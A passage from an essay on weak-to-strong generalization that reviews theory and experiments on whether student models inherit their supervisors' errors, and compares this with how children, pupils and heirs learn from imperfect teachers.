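A line of theory explains why two equally accurate supervisors can produce such different students. It measures error as the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the correct values, and it assumes a student can represent only a limited range of patterns. A very simple student, for example, might represent only straight lines. When trained on a supervisor's labels, it learns the line closest to them. If the supervisor's slope is wrong, the student's will be too, but if the supervisor's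 predictions vary up and down around the right line, the student leaves out that variation because a straight line can't represent it.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit measures how far the trained student's predictions still are from the supervisor's labels. The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. If everything the student can represent is a floor, the correct answers are a point on the floor and the supervisor's answers are a point above it. Training moves the student's predictions to the point on the floor directly below the supervisor's answers. This point is closer to the correct answers than the supervisor's point is, and the squared distance is smaller by the square of the supervisor's height above the floor, which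 is the misfit.

In experiments on artificial and real data, the student's gain over its supervisor was almost equal to the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to tasks where the model sorts things into categories, as in most of Burns and colleagues' experiments. Yao and colleagues point out that this result creates a problem, because a student gains by disagreeing with its supervisor but training reduces that disagreement. They also show that a student which imitates its supervisor closely takes on the supervisor's misplaced confidence. If the supervisor is 90 per cent sure of answers that are right only 70 per cent of the time, a close imitator will be too.

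Charikar and colleagues' basic theorem assumes that the correct answers lie on the floor, which means that the student could represent the whole truth. They allow for small departures from this, but Li and Cai work out what happens when the departure is large. If the student can draw only straight lines and the truth is curved, the student loses the curve however good its labels are. In the simplest case, where the student always ends up at the point on the floor directly below its labels:

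student's error = the truth it cannot represent + the part of the supervisor's error it can represent

The rest of the supervisor's error disappears. Li and Cai give an example with two sets of supervisors whose average error is the same:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' error that the student can represent | 1 | 4 |
| Supervisors' error that it cannot represent | 4 | 1 |
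| Supervisors' total error | 5 | 5 |
| Truth that the student cannot represent | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The student loses 2 units of truth in both cases. In the first, it also gets rid of 4 units of error, so it does better than its supervisors. In the second, it gets rid of only 1, so it does worse.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle it

Li and Cai prove that, in general, measuring how much a student disagrees with its supervisor is not enough to predict the student's gain without an answer key, although the 2024 theorem seemed to make this possible. They construct two situations in which the supervisors give identical answers, and so do the students trained on them, but the truth differs. The supervisors' answers include a component that the students cannot represent and therefore leave out. In the first situation that component is correct, and the student's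 error is 4.25, higher than the supervisor's 3.25. In the second it is wrong, and the student's error is 8.25, lower than the supervisor's 11.25.

When a student disagrees with its supervisor, it may be discarding a mistake or losing something true, and no number of unlabelled questions can show which. A few known correct answers can help. If the aim is to choose how much to trust each of several supervisors, the number of correct answers needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how much their students differ, and it does not grow with the size of the student.

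The proofs cover only simple students, such as a linear probe on a network whose other values stay fixed, and Li and Cai tested the results only on artificial data. A fully fine-tuned large language model can represent almost any pattern, so if the proofs were applied to it literally, it would inherit all of its teacher's errors.

Even so, the way a student represents its inputs clearly affects what it copies. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe a crude supervisor that labels film reviews and similar texts positive if they contain "incredible", negative if they contain "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that represents a text only as a list of words can copy this rule exactly by checking for the two words, and then learns nothing else. But a linear probe on a pretrained language model, which represents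 texts with similar meanings in similar ways, corrected some of the rule's mistakes and did reasonably well on texts that contained neither word.

### Training time, labels and size

Three papers from 2026 describe other ways a student can fail to learn its supervisor's errors, even if it could represent them. All three study simple models in which training adjusts only one layer of weights.

In Oliveira and Paquette (2026), *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, the student has unlimited capacity and would eventually reproduce its teacher exactly. It does better than the teacher only if training stops early. This works because the student learns some patterns much faster than others. After training for a time t, it has learned this share of a pattern:

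share learned = 1 − e^(−s × t)

Here s is the strength of the pattern, which is high for broad, simple patterns and low for intricate ones. If a broad pattern has a strength of 1 and an intricate one has a strength of 0.01, then by time 5 the student has learned 99 per cent of the broad pattern and 5 per cent of the intricate one. By time 500, it has learned 99 per cent of the intricate one too. If the truth is broad and the teacher's errors are intricate, a student that stops at time 5 has learned nearly all of the truth and few of the errors.

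The benefit can be large. If error is measured as a share of the variation in the correct answers, the student's error can be no lower than the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.01 could at best produce a student with an error of 0.0001. For some tasks the student gets close to this limit. But if the truth has both broad and intricate parts, no single time to stop training suits both. And if the teacher is too small to have learned a pattern, its labels contain almost no trace of that pattern, and the student cannot recover it.

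This matches the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw during training. It also suggests how to apply Li and Cai's formula to large networks. A fully fine-tuned model may be able to represent its supervisor's errors, but short training gives it time to learn only some of them.

Limiting the number of labels can have a similar effect. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the student the same capacity as its teacher and let the training run to the end. The student beat the teacher when the number of weak labels fell within a certain range. With too few labels it learned too little of the truth, and with too many it also learned the teacher's errors. They point out that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in real language models, where adding more of the teacher's labels eventually eliminated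 the student's advantage. When the student is larger than its teacher, either the number of labels or the student's size can filter out the teacher's errors, depending on which is scarcer.

In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the filter is partly a penalty that keeps the student's weights small. A well-chosen penalty and model size can make the student's error fall faster than the teacher's as the data grows, but only if the teacher's own settings were poorly chosen. Some of the improvement in weak-to-strong training may therefore come from undoing careless training of the supervisor. A person supervising an AI model, however, has limits that better settings would not remove.

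### Models that make the same mistakes

These theories imply that a student should gain more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this on language models. They first needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy, because two accurate models will agree often by chance. The basic form of the measure is:

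similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. If two models are each right on 90 per cent of questions and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so chance agreement is 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, which is halfway between 82 and 100, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they give the same wrong answer.

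The researchers trained three strong models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on labels from four weaker ones, of 1 to 3 billion, using 15 of Burns and colleagues' language tasks and the confidence loss. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85). But some students also started further behind their supervisors in accuracy, which gave them more room to improve. After the researchers allowed for this, the correlation shrank to −0.35. That is still unlikely to be chance, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the experiment cannot show that the difference caused the gain.

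Goel and colleagues also looked separately at the questions on which the supervisor and the comparison student, trained on correct answers, disagreed:

| Supervisor | Comparison student | How often the student trained on weak labels was right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 71.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 42.2% |

In the first row, the student avoided about 72 per cent of the mistakes that a strong model could have been expected to avoid. The second row covers questions that the supervisor got right and the comparison student got wrong. The student answered 42 per cent of these correctly. This figure may overstate what it learned from the supervisor, because two copies of a model with different training will sometimes differ by chance on questions that are hard for both.

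These figures understate how much the student had learned from its supervisor. It did better on the training questions, but on new ones it more often reverted to the answers it had tended to give before training. As a result, it avoided some of the supervisor's mistakes but also missed some of what the supervisor knew.

On average, the students scored 75.1 per cent before training and 82.5 per cent after training on weak labels. The supervisors scored 79.2 per cent and the comparison students 86.3 per cent, which gives a PGR of about 0.46. A student that answered correctly whenever either its supervisor or the comparison student did would have scored 89.2 per cent, so the comparison student is not a true ceiling.

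Models may be becoming more alike. Goel and colleagues compared 130 publicly available models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If this continues, a strong student may have less to gain from an AI supervisor. The two would also share some mistakes from the start, and these would not be revealed by looking at where the student disagrees with its labels or by checking the labels against a similar model.

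### Chains of human learners

People also filter what they learn, which is easiest to see when a lesson passes along a chain of people. In the 1930s, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people reproduce something from memory and gave each person's version to the next to memorize. He concluded that the versions fit the participants' biases better as the chain grew longer.

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated learning*, ran a similar experiment using the relationship between two quantities, which can be drawn as a curve on a graph. Each person learned the relationship from examples and then took a test, and their answers, right or wrong, became the next person's examples. According to Dallinger's *Transmitting functions*, a demonstration version of the experiment, what people passed on returned over time to what individual learners had believed beforehand.

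A small calculation shows how this can happen even if everyone learns sensibly. Suppose that there are only two possible curves, one rising and one falling, and that before any lesson people think a rising curve is 80 per cent likely. Each lesson is a single hint that points to the teacher's curve nine times out of ten. The learner combines the hint with the prior expectation using Bayes' rule, then adopts each curve as often as its probability suggests. If the first teacher believes in the falling curve, the chance that later learners believe in the rising one is:

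| Learner | Chance of believing in the rising curve |
|---|---|
| First | 37% |
| Second | 57% |
| Fifth | 77% |
| Much later | 80% |

The final figure is the expectation the learners started with. It would be the same if the first teacher had believed in the rising curve, and it does not depend on which curve is correct. The chain therefore mostly removes the belief in the falling curve, whether that curve is an error or the truth.

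The result depends on how people choose between the possibilities. If each learner always adopted the likelier curve, the prior expectation would have no lasting effect in this example. Each learner would follow the hint, and because hints mislead one time in ten in either direction, long chains would end up evenly split. Real people may not follow either rule exactly. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning*, it is well established more broadly that what survives in such chains changes to suit the biases of the people who learn and reproduce it.

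The learners in these chains were no more capable than their teachers, so they were not heirs in the full sense. Weak-to-strong training also involves only one handover, whereas a chain can build up many small distortions. In the example, the first learner still believes in the falling curve 63 per cent of the time. The chains are therefore good evidence of the direction in which learners change a lesson, but weak evidence of how far a single capable learner would change it. Goel and colleagues' students changed in the same direction, falling back on their earlier tendencies on new questions.

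### Pupils who already have a wrong idea

If learners filter out what does not fit their expectations, correct teaching should also fail when it contradicts something they already believe. Science lessons can test this, because many pupils arrive with misconceptions, such as the belief that heavy objects always fall faster than light ones. In *Understanding Misconceptions*, an article for teachers, Sadler and Sonnert explain that their research is based on the view that learning is partly unlearning.

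In *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning in Middle School Physical Science Classrooms*, Sadler, Sonnert and colleagues (2013) studied 9,556 American pupils and their 181 teachers. Pupils and teachers took tests with 20 questions in common several times during the school year. Some questions had one very popular wrong answer, which the researchers took as a sign of a misconception.

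On questions without a popular wrong answer, the teacher only needed to know the right answer for pupils to learn more. On questions with a popular wrong answer, pupils gained much more if the teacher could also identify the wrong answer most pupils would choose than if the teacher knew only the right one.

The researchers did not assign pupils to teachers, and teachers who can spot misconceptions may also be better in other ways. But general teaching skill would probably help on every kind of question, and the ability to spot misconceptions made a difference mainly on questions where pupils had a popular wrong idea.

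These teachers knew more than their pupils, the reverse of weak-to-strong training, so the study tests only the half of the theory about lost truth. The material the pupils failed to learn was often correct. They could have learned it, since pupils with well-informed teachers did. The obstacle was therefore more like Oliveira and Paquette's slowly learned patterns than a truth the learner cannot represent at all. A closer human match to the machine experiments would follow pupils whose teachers chose the popular wrong answer themselves, and check whether the ablest pupils chose it too.

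Simon's case shows the other half of the theory, since he dropped many of his parents' erratic errors but kept the wrong vehicle sign that they used most of the time. Together with the science lessons, his case suggests that one filter removes both errors and truths that the learner finds unnatural, though none of these researchers makes that comparison. The filter never depends on whether the lesson is true, but "unnatural" means something different in each case: rare in the input for Simon, contrary to an existing belief for the science pupils, and slow to learn or impossible to represent for the student models.

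The first two views are therefore each right about some errors. A capable student will probably not repeat a human supervisor's careless slips. It is more likely to repeat a misconception that many people share, because a language model has already learned it in pretraining. The same model may have trouble learning a correct label that contradicts what most people have written.

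## Whether a more capable learner copies less

Learners can copy a teacher's errors when those errors follow a pattern, but some may do so more readily than others. If more capable learners copy fewer errors, people have less reason to worry about supervising models more capable than themselves. The evidence from machines seems to conflict with the evidence from people. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger student models repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. Among people, adults reproduce an inconsistent language more exactly than young children do, and some studies find that older children copy more useless steps than younger ones.

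### Larger students and their supervisors' errors

Burns and colleagues were surprised that larger students copied less, because a larger network has more capacity to fit its supervisor's labels, including the errors. They ran the training to its full length, so the result did not come from stopping before the large students had learned the errors. The trend appeared on both the language tasks and the preference task. It was especially strong on questions the supervisor got wrong, and it held when the researchers considered the models' confidence as well as their answers.

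They tentatively suggest that a pretrained model has trouble fitting a smaller model's errors, at least when it has relatively few examples to learn from. But with more labels, a large student might learn the errors, as the students in Zeinalpour and Najafi's simple models did. The trend could also weaken or even reverse under human supervision, because people's mistakes are more familiar to a model than a small network's are.

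Agreement is also an imperfect measure of copying. When a question has only two possible answers, a student that gets it wrong automatically agrees with a supervisor that got it wrong, whatever the reason. Smaller students make more mistakes anyway, so they will seem to copy more. Suppose a supervisor gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and that two students always get the other 60 right. Their results on those 40 questions might be:

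| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after training on correct answers | 24 | 8 |
| Wrong after training on weak labels | 32 | 20 |
| Extra mistakes due to the weak labels | 8 | 12 |
| Agreement with the supervisor's errors | 80% | 50% |

The larger student agrees with far fewer of the supervisor's errors, yet it lost more answers because of the weak labels, missing 12 that it could have got right while the smaller student missed 8. As a share of what each could have gained, the larger student lost less (12 of 32, compared with 8 of 16), so its PGR is higher, at about 0.63 compared with 0.5.

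On the real language tasks, PGR rose with the size of the student, so the larger students' advantage there was probably genuine. In chess, PGR fell as students got larger, so even among machines, greater size does not always help a student get past its supervisor's errors.

### Adults and children learning an inconsistent language

Simon, the deaf boy who signed more consistently than his parents, was just one child in an unusual home. In *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, Hudson Kam and Newport (2005) tried to reproduce his situation in the laboratory with an invented language in which a short, meaningless word, or marker, could follow a noun. In their first experiment, 27 adults learned versions of the language in which the marker appeared unpredictably. Only four used it according to a fixed rule. As a group, the adults used the marker about as often as they had heard it.

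The second experiment compared adults with children aged five to seven. Over six short sessions, an experimenter acted out scenes with toys and described them in "Sillyspeak", a 17-word language. Seven of the children heard the marker after 60 per cent of the nouns. Five of the seven later followed a fixed rule, but only one of them always used the marker, while the other four never used it.

Those four may have been following the majority pattern in what they heard. The children had first learned the nouns without the marker, and if those lessons count, the marker followed only 35 per cent of the nouns they heard. The comparison with adults is also weak. Only four adults heard the same inconsistent version. Two of them used the marker inconsistently and two never used it. The difference between the age groups was statistically reliable only when the researchers included the adults from the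 first experiment.

In *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input*, Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2022) made the language easier to learn. It had six nouns, and one of two markers, "ka" or "po", followed every noun. In the inconsistent version, the markers varied unpredictably, with "ka" appearing 67 per cent of the time and "po" 33 per cent. Nine adults and fifteen children aged about five or six learned this version. According to Newport, who described the results before publication, the adults reproduced the 67/33 mixture very closely, while the children used "ka" about 90 per cent of the time. Older children fell in between.

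The children regularized only when they could not predict which marker would appear. In another version of the language, "po" was equally rare but each noun always took the same marker, and children learned both markers, so rarity alone does not explain why "po" was dropped.

If "ka" were the correct form and "po" a mistake, the children would have closed 23 points of a 33-point gap, for a PGR of about 0.7. If "po" were correct, the children's PGR would be about −0.3, because they used it less than their teacher did. The adults' PGR would be about 0 in either case. Newport doesn't calculate PGR, and neither marker was really a mistake, but the figures show how much a regularizing learner depends on the teacher being right more often than not.

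Copying as closely as the adults seem to have done would not necessarily hurt a student model's score. On Burns and colleagues' language tasks, a student's answer is whichever of two options it gives the higher probability. A student that had learned the mixture as exactly as the adults did would give "ka" a probability of 67 per cent, so it would answer "ka" every time. The difference between adults and children matters more when a model chooses its words at random according to their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' chess models, for example, surpassed their human teachers only when the models almost always played the move they gave the highest probability.

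Children also change lessons that are consistent. Most of the world's languages put adjectives and numbers on the same side of the noun, as English does in "red cars" and "three cars". In an experiment that was still under way when Newport described it, children and adults learned languages that always put one before the noun and the other after it. Adults learned this order, but 94 per cent of the four- and five-year-olds preferred to put both on the same side. Six- and seven-year-olds had a weaker preference for the same change. The youngest children copied least, and in this case that made them worse at the language they were learning.

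### Whether children's limits help them

Newport explains these age differences with the "less is more" hypothesis. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Children's Language Advantage*, it holds that children learn languages better than adults because they have fewer mental resources. They pick up small parts of the language first, while adults try to analyse all its complexities from the start. In the "ka" and "po" experiment, a young child can't keep track of both markers and how often each appears, as an adult can, so she settles on the one she hears most.

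If so, adults should also regularize when a language is complicated enough to overwhelm them, and Hudson Kam and Newport (2009) found that they do. *Getting it right by getting it wrong* used languages in which one main marker competed with a varying number of rarer ones. Adults reproduced the mixture when there were few rarer markers, but when there were many, they used the main marker almost all the time. Adults had no trouble learning equally rare markers that each had a consistent place in the language.

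More direct tests of memory have been less favourable. Austin and colleagues describe experiments that put more strain on adults' memories to try to make them learn like children. Some of these adults regularized more, but others did not change. Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, conclude that memory limits may contribute but are unlikely to be the main cause. A review, *More is more in language learning*, finds little or no evidence that limited capacity helps anyone learn a language, and notes that reduced capacity is associated with childhood language disorders. It suggests that children may instead benefit from knowing less, because they have fewer existing habits that interfere with learning.

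Some regularization may come from the difficulty of speaking rather than from what children have learned. In *When regularization gets it wrong*, Schwab, Lew-Williams and Goldberg (2018) taught adults and six-year-olds two new words that accompany nouns. The meaning of the noun usually determined which word to use. Adults learned this rule, while children ignored it when speaking and overused one of the words. But when the children only had to choose between the two words, they picked each about equally often and were more accurate with nouns they already knew. The researchers think the children had trouble retrieving the right word from a system they had only partly learned.

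The Sillyspeak experiment contains a similar mismatch. Most of the children who heard the marker inconsistently never said it, but as a group they rated sentences with it 3.5 out of 4 on average, and sentences without it only 2.5. A learner's speech can therefore be simpler than the learner's knowledge. Schwab and colleagues' results also show a drawback of regularizing, because the children removed variation that was part of the language they were being taught.

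Chen and Schuler (2022) point out that children do not always regularize forms that vary by chance. In one experiment that Austin and colleagues describe, a marker followed 75 per cent of subject nouns and 25 per cent of object nouns. Children regularized this marker less than one whose use was unrelated to grammar, so they evidently noticed the partial pattern and kept some of it.

Another possibility is that children have helpful expectations about how languages work. Perkins and Hunter (2026) built a computer model of a learner that finds grammatical rules in messy data. It succeeds because it considers only a restricted set of possible rules. This is also a limit, but on the patterns a learner considers rather than on its memory. As with the straight-line student in the theory of weak-to-strong training, such a limit helps only if the true pattern is among those the learner considers.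 Otherwise it can cause errors, as it did for the children who rearranged a perfectly consistent word order.

### Useless steps at different ages

Several studies have found that overimitation increases as children grow up, whereas it should fade if knowing more made people copy less. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, cite earlier experiments in which adults copied useless steps more faithfully than preschoolers did.

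Whiten and colleagues studied visitors at Edinburgh Zoo and found no significant difference in copying between children aged four to nine, older children and adults. Of the 100 people who saw a stranger open the transparent box, 84 copied at least some of the useless steps. Only 18 of the 121 visitors who had not seen this performed any of those steps. Of the 84 who copied, 78 removed the bolts, which was a useless step, in the same way as the stranger, by pushing or by dragging.

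The visitors who saw no demonstration show that people of all these ages could open the box efficiently by themselves. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers included in this group some adults who had started on the box before the stranger could begin. These adults may have liked to work things out for themselves, but that could not explain why so many of the people who did watch the demonstration copied it.

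*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) provides the clearest evidence that children copy actions even when they can tell those actions are unnecessary. The study used objects so simple that children were unlikely to misunderstand how they worked. An adult might unclip a box, tap the lid twice with a finger, and then take out a toy duck. The researchers told each of the 94 children, aged five to eight, to get the toy out as quickly as possible. Children who watched the adult in person copied the unnecessary action on an average of 2.9 of five objects, compared with 1.2 for those who watched a video. Copying increased with age, but only among children who had watched in person.

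Afterwards, the children rated each action on a scale from sensible to silly. Older children saw a bigger difference between the useful and useless actions than younger ones did. Children also rated the actions they had copied as slightly sillier than those they had left out, though this difference was only just statistically significant. So the older children were better at recognizing the useless actions but still copied more of them. A stronger response to the person in front of them can explain this extra copying, whereas ignorance about the actions can't.

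Adults can also stop copying very suddenly. McGuigan and colleagues showed students how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, sometimes with five useless actions and sometimes without. The number of useless actions they copied depended on the mix of demonstrations:

| Demonstrations with useless actions | Demonstrations without | Average number copied, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
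| 3 | 1 | 2.8 |

Whether the demonstrators stayed in the room made no detectable difference. The students who had seen three inefficient demonstrations and one efficient one thought the experiment was over when an experimenter asked them to check whether a second box still contained its reward. This time they performed almost none of the useless actions, averaging 0.5 if they had watched four different demonstrators and 0.1 if they had watched two. Lyons and colleagues had tried a similar trick on preschoolers, who mostly kept copying.

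These students stopped copying when they thought nobody was testing them, while adults at the zoo copied without knowing about any test. One likely reason for the difference is that the students had already seen the efficient method work, while the zoo visitors had seen only one way to open the box. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits the table, where one efficient demonstration greatly reduced copying when people saw only one inefficient demonstration.

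### What grows with age and what grows with size

Memory, knowledge and responsiveness to other people all increase during childhood, but they affect copying in different ways. A better memory makes exact copying possible and may partly explain why adults can reproduce a 67/33 mixture, although the evidence for this is disputed. Knowledge of the task lets a learner recognize an error and leave it out, as McGuigan and colleagues' students did with the second box. A wish to fit in can lead people to copy a step they know to be useless. Whether an eight-year-old copies more or less than a five-year-old therefore depends on which of the three matters most in the situation.

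For a student model, size alone is most like memory. A network with more adjustable values can store more exceptions, including its supervisor's mistakes, which should make it copy more. But Burns and colleagues' larger models were also pretrained with far more computation and had learned more about the tasks. Their trend most plausibly means that the extra knowledge reduced copying more than the extra capacity increased it, but this is an inference, because the two increased together in their experiments.

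The human wish to fit in has no obvious counterpart in AI training, since student models of every size are rewarded in the same way for matching their labels. The rise in human overimitation with age is therefore poor evidence that larger models will copy more.

Knowledge can also either reduce or increase copying, because knowing which mistakes people make helps a model predict a human supervisor's wrong answers. Judging by the zoo visitors, people may copy a method even when they could have found a better one. According to the review of language learning, what adults already know may make a new language harder to learn.

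"More capable" is therefore too vague to predict whether a learner will copy. An adult has a better memory than a five-year-old, but the five-year-old will usually end up speaking a new language better. The adults in the "ka" and "po" experiment copied more than the children, so the more capable learners copied more if capability means memory, but less if it means eventual success with languages.

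Researchers could separate these factors far more easily in machines than in people. They could compare students of the same size with different amounts of pretraining, and students of different sizes that reached the same score when trained on correct answers. If knowledge explains the trend Burns and colleagues found, more pretraining should reduce copying in the first comparison, and larger students should copy at least as much as smaller ones in the second, especially when they have many labels to learn from. Repeating both comparisons with human labels would test whether models with more knowledge of human mistakes are more likely to repeat them.

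## What heirs can check without their elders

A learner who knows more can drop more of a teacher's errors, but the comparison between human heirs and student models depends most on where that knowledge came from. An immigrant's daughter who speaks better English than her parents may have worked it out from their imperfect English or learned it from the neighbours. If she learned it from the neighbours, her success is poor evidence about weak-to-strong training, where the student has one supervisor and no equivalent of the neighbours.

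Independent access is a learner's means of finding out what is right without going through the teacher. Suppose a farmer teaches his daughter to plough straight up and down the hillside. She may see physical evidence, such as brown water running down the furrows after a storm. She may learn from other people, such as a neighbour who ploughs along the contours. She may see the consequences of acting by ploughing one field each way and comparing the harvests. And if the soil fails and she goes hungry, she experiences the harm herself, which gives her a reason to care about the harvest that muddy water alone would not.

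A student model in the basic experiment has none of these while it trains on weak labels. It cannot ask a second supervisor or try out an answer and see what happens. Anything it knows beyond those labels comes from pretraining.

### Accents

People who learn a language as adults usually keep a foreign accent, but their children seldom pick it up if they grow up among native speakers. The psychologist Judith Rich Harris used this to argue that peers shape children more than parents do. The linguist J. K. Chambers described a Toronto boy, the son of eastern European immigrants, who sounded like the other local children and did not seem to hear his parents' accents as foreign.

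An accent is a systematic error. A German speaker who says "vine" for "wine" may do so nearly every time, so a child who heard only him could not learn the right sound by copying the one he uses most. Immigrants' children avoid the error because they hear the right sound from other people. Simon, the deaf boy who learned sign language only from his parents, improved on their signing, but mainly where they were usually right. He kept their wrong sign for a vehicle, which regular contact with fluent signers would probably have corrected.

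This comparison is a loose inference, because learning pronunciation differs from learning the grammar of signs. Still, it suggests that a capable learner can remove many erratic errors alone but usually needs a source independent of its elders to remove systematic ones.

### Pupils whose teachers barely know the subject

Researchers can test this on a much larger scale in schools, because in some countries many teachers have not mastered what they teach. Brunetti, Büchel and colleagues (2021) found in *Inadequate Teacher Content Knowledge and What to Do About It* that primary mathematics teachers in one department of El Salvador knew 47 per cent of the curriculum they taught. If pupils can learn from books what such a teacher doesn't know, the teacher's ignorance should do less harm where books are plentiful.

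It is hard to measure the harm, because teachers who know more also tend to work in better schools. Metzler and Woessmann (2010), in *The Impact of Teacher Subject Knowledge on Student Achievement*, got round this with data from Peru, where the government had tested sixth-graders and their teachers in both mathematics and reading. They compared each pupil's two scores with the two scores of the same teacher:

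pupil's maths score − pupil's reading score = β × (teacher's maths score − teacher's reading score) + other differences between the subjects

Suppose a teacher is much stronger in mathematics than in reading. If her pupils are also stronger in mathematics, her knowledge is a likely cause, because her enthusiasm and the pupils' home lives are much the same for both subjects. The main analysis covered 4,302 pupils in schools with only one class per grade, so nobody could have assigned the pupils who were good at mathematics to teachers who were also good at it.

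The estimate of β was 0.047, so pupils scored 0.047 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out scores are) higher when their teacher scored one standard deviation higher. This estimate is too low because a short test measures knowledge only roughly, and subtracting one rough score from another makes the result rougher still. Metzler and Woessmann estimated that only 46 per cent of the variation in the teachers' score differences was real. Dividing 0.047 by 0.46 gives a corrected effect of about 0.10. At that rate, a pupil who moved from a teacher at the 5th percentile of knowledge to an average one would gain about 0.17 standard deviations in a year.

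So pupils lose something when their teacher knows little, though not a great deal. The loss may be small because they find the right answers elsewhere, or because they learn very little from anyone. Altinok and Nguyen-Van (2022), in *Smarter Teachers, Smarter Students?*, found no significant effect of teachers' knowledge in most of the six African countries they studied, and one of their explanations is that teachers were often absent.

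Bietenbeck, Piopiunik and Wiederhold (2015), in *Africa's Skill Tragedy*, looked directly at textbooks. They applied a similar method to about 75,000 sixth-graders in 13 countries of sub-Saharan Africa, where more than 40 per cent of pupils had no textbook or shared one with at least two classmates. Before any correction for rough measurement, their results work out as:

effect of teacher's knowledge = 0.027 + 0.017 × access to textbooks

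Books and knowledgeable teachers seem to work best together. The effect of teacher knowledge is only 0.01 in a school where access to books is one standard deviation below average, and would be about 0.044 in a school one standard deviation above. It rises by 0.017 with each standard deviation of access. If books stood in for the teacher, that figure would be negative, because knowledgeable teachers would matter least where pupils had plenty of books.

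In an earlier study in Kenya, free textbooks had not improved the average pupil's results. The researchers who ran it concluded that most pupils could not read the books, which were in English. Bietenbeck and colleagues suggest a new explanation, that the teachers may not have known enough to use the books well. In either case, the pupils had the right answers in front of them but could not use them.

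A textbook's subject may matter too. Spaull (2011), in *A Preliminary Analysis of SACMEQ III South Africa*, analysed tests of 9,083 sixth-graders. Pupils who had their own reading textbook, or shared it with one other pupil, read significantly better than those who shared with more. Mathematics textbooks made no detectable difference to mathematics scores. Perhaps a child can practise reading alone with a book but needs someone to explain fractions, though Spaull does not propose this.

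The evidence conflicts on whether teachers' knowledge matters more in richer or poorer schools. It should matter less in richer schools, where pupils presumably have more ways to make up for a teacher's ignorance. A Kenyan study of 72 primary schools fits this. According to the newspaper report *Study shows some teachers weaker than their pupils* (Otieno), teachers' and pupils' mathematics scores were related in some of the lowest-ranked schools but not in the top-ranked ones. But in South Africa, Spaull found that teachers' knowledge had roughly half as much effect among the poorest 80 per cent of pupils as among the richest fifth. Bietenbeck, Piopiunik and Wiederhold (2018), in a later version of their paper, found an effect only in the more developed African countries. These two results deserve more weight than the simple correlation from Kenya because both analyses took account of other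 differences between pupils.

The size of the effect is also in dispute. Like the earlier studies, Bietenbeck, Irmert and Sepahvand (2022) compared each pupil's performance across subjects. They found a large benefit from teachers' knowledge in sub-Saharan Africa.

### Did any pupils outscore their teachers?

A pupil who beat her own teacher on the same test would be closer to an heir, but there is little good evidence of this. Despite the headline on Otieno's report, the Kenyan teachers averaged 60 per cent and the pupils 46. One teacher scored only 17 per cent, but the teachers' test was like those for trainee teachers and was probably harder than the pupils'. The Peruvian tests had no questions in common, so nobody can compare those scores either.

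The South African teachers' and pupils' scores can be compared because the two tests shared many questions and the organisers put the results on one scale. The weakest tenth of reading teachers scored about 641 and the average pupil 498, with a standard deviation of 115. If pupils' scores followed a bell curve, about 11 per cent would have scored above 641. However, the best readers were mostly in wealthy schools, and few of them may have had such weak teachers. To show whether pupils read better than their own teachers, a survey would have to match the two and record what else the pupils had learned from.

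Most of these children were less capable than their teachers, which limits the comparison with student models. An eleven-year-old may not understand a textbook unless someone explains it, while a large language model can make good use of one without help. The schools show only that a source of right answers doesn't help a learner who can't use it.

### László Polgár's daughters

László Polgár, a Hungarian educational psychologist and modest chess player, set out to raise exceptional players. He taught his three daughters at home and started them on chess very young. Susan and Judit both became grandmasters in 1991. Judit was 15, then the youngest age on record, and she later reached the world's top ten. Sofia became an International Master, one title below grandmaster.

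Their father could not have judged most of the moves they eventually played, but chess did not require him to. If a move is bad, a good opponent can punish it, whatever the teacher thinks. The rating system turns such results into a measure of skill. It first predicts what share of the points a player should win against a given opponent:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Against someone rated 200 points higher, a player should score about 0.24 points per game, or 2.4 over ten games. If she scores 5 instead, her rating goes up, even if nobody understands how she did it.

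The sisters also had stronger coaches and opponents, and a large collection of recorded games. They therefore learned from other people as well as from the results of their own moves, and we can't tell from their case how much each contributed. The case is also famous because it succeeded, while parents who tried something similar and failed seldom become well known. Still, it shows that a weak teacher can be enough when the teacher supplies the goal and the hours of practice, and something else corrects the moves.

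Burns and colleagues' student models in chess had no such correction. They trained on the moves a weak model chose, right or wrong, and never tested those moves in a game. This may partly explain why much weaker supervisors sometimes left them worse at puzzles than they had been before this training.

### What the student had already read

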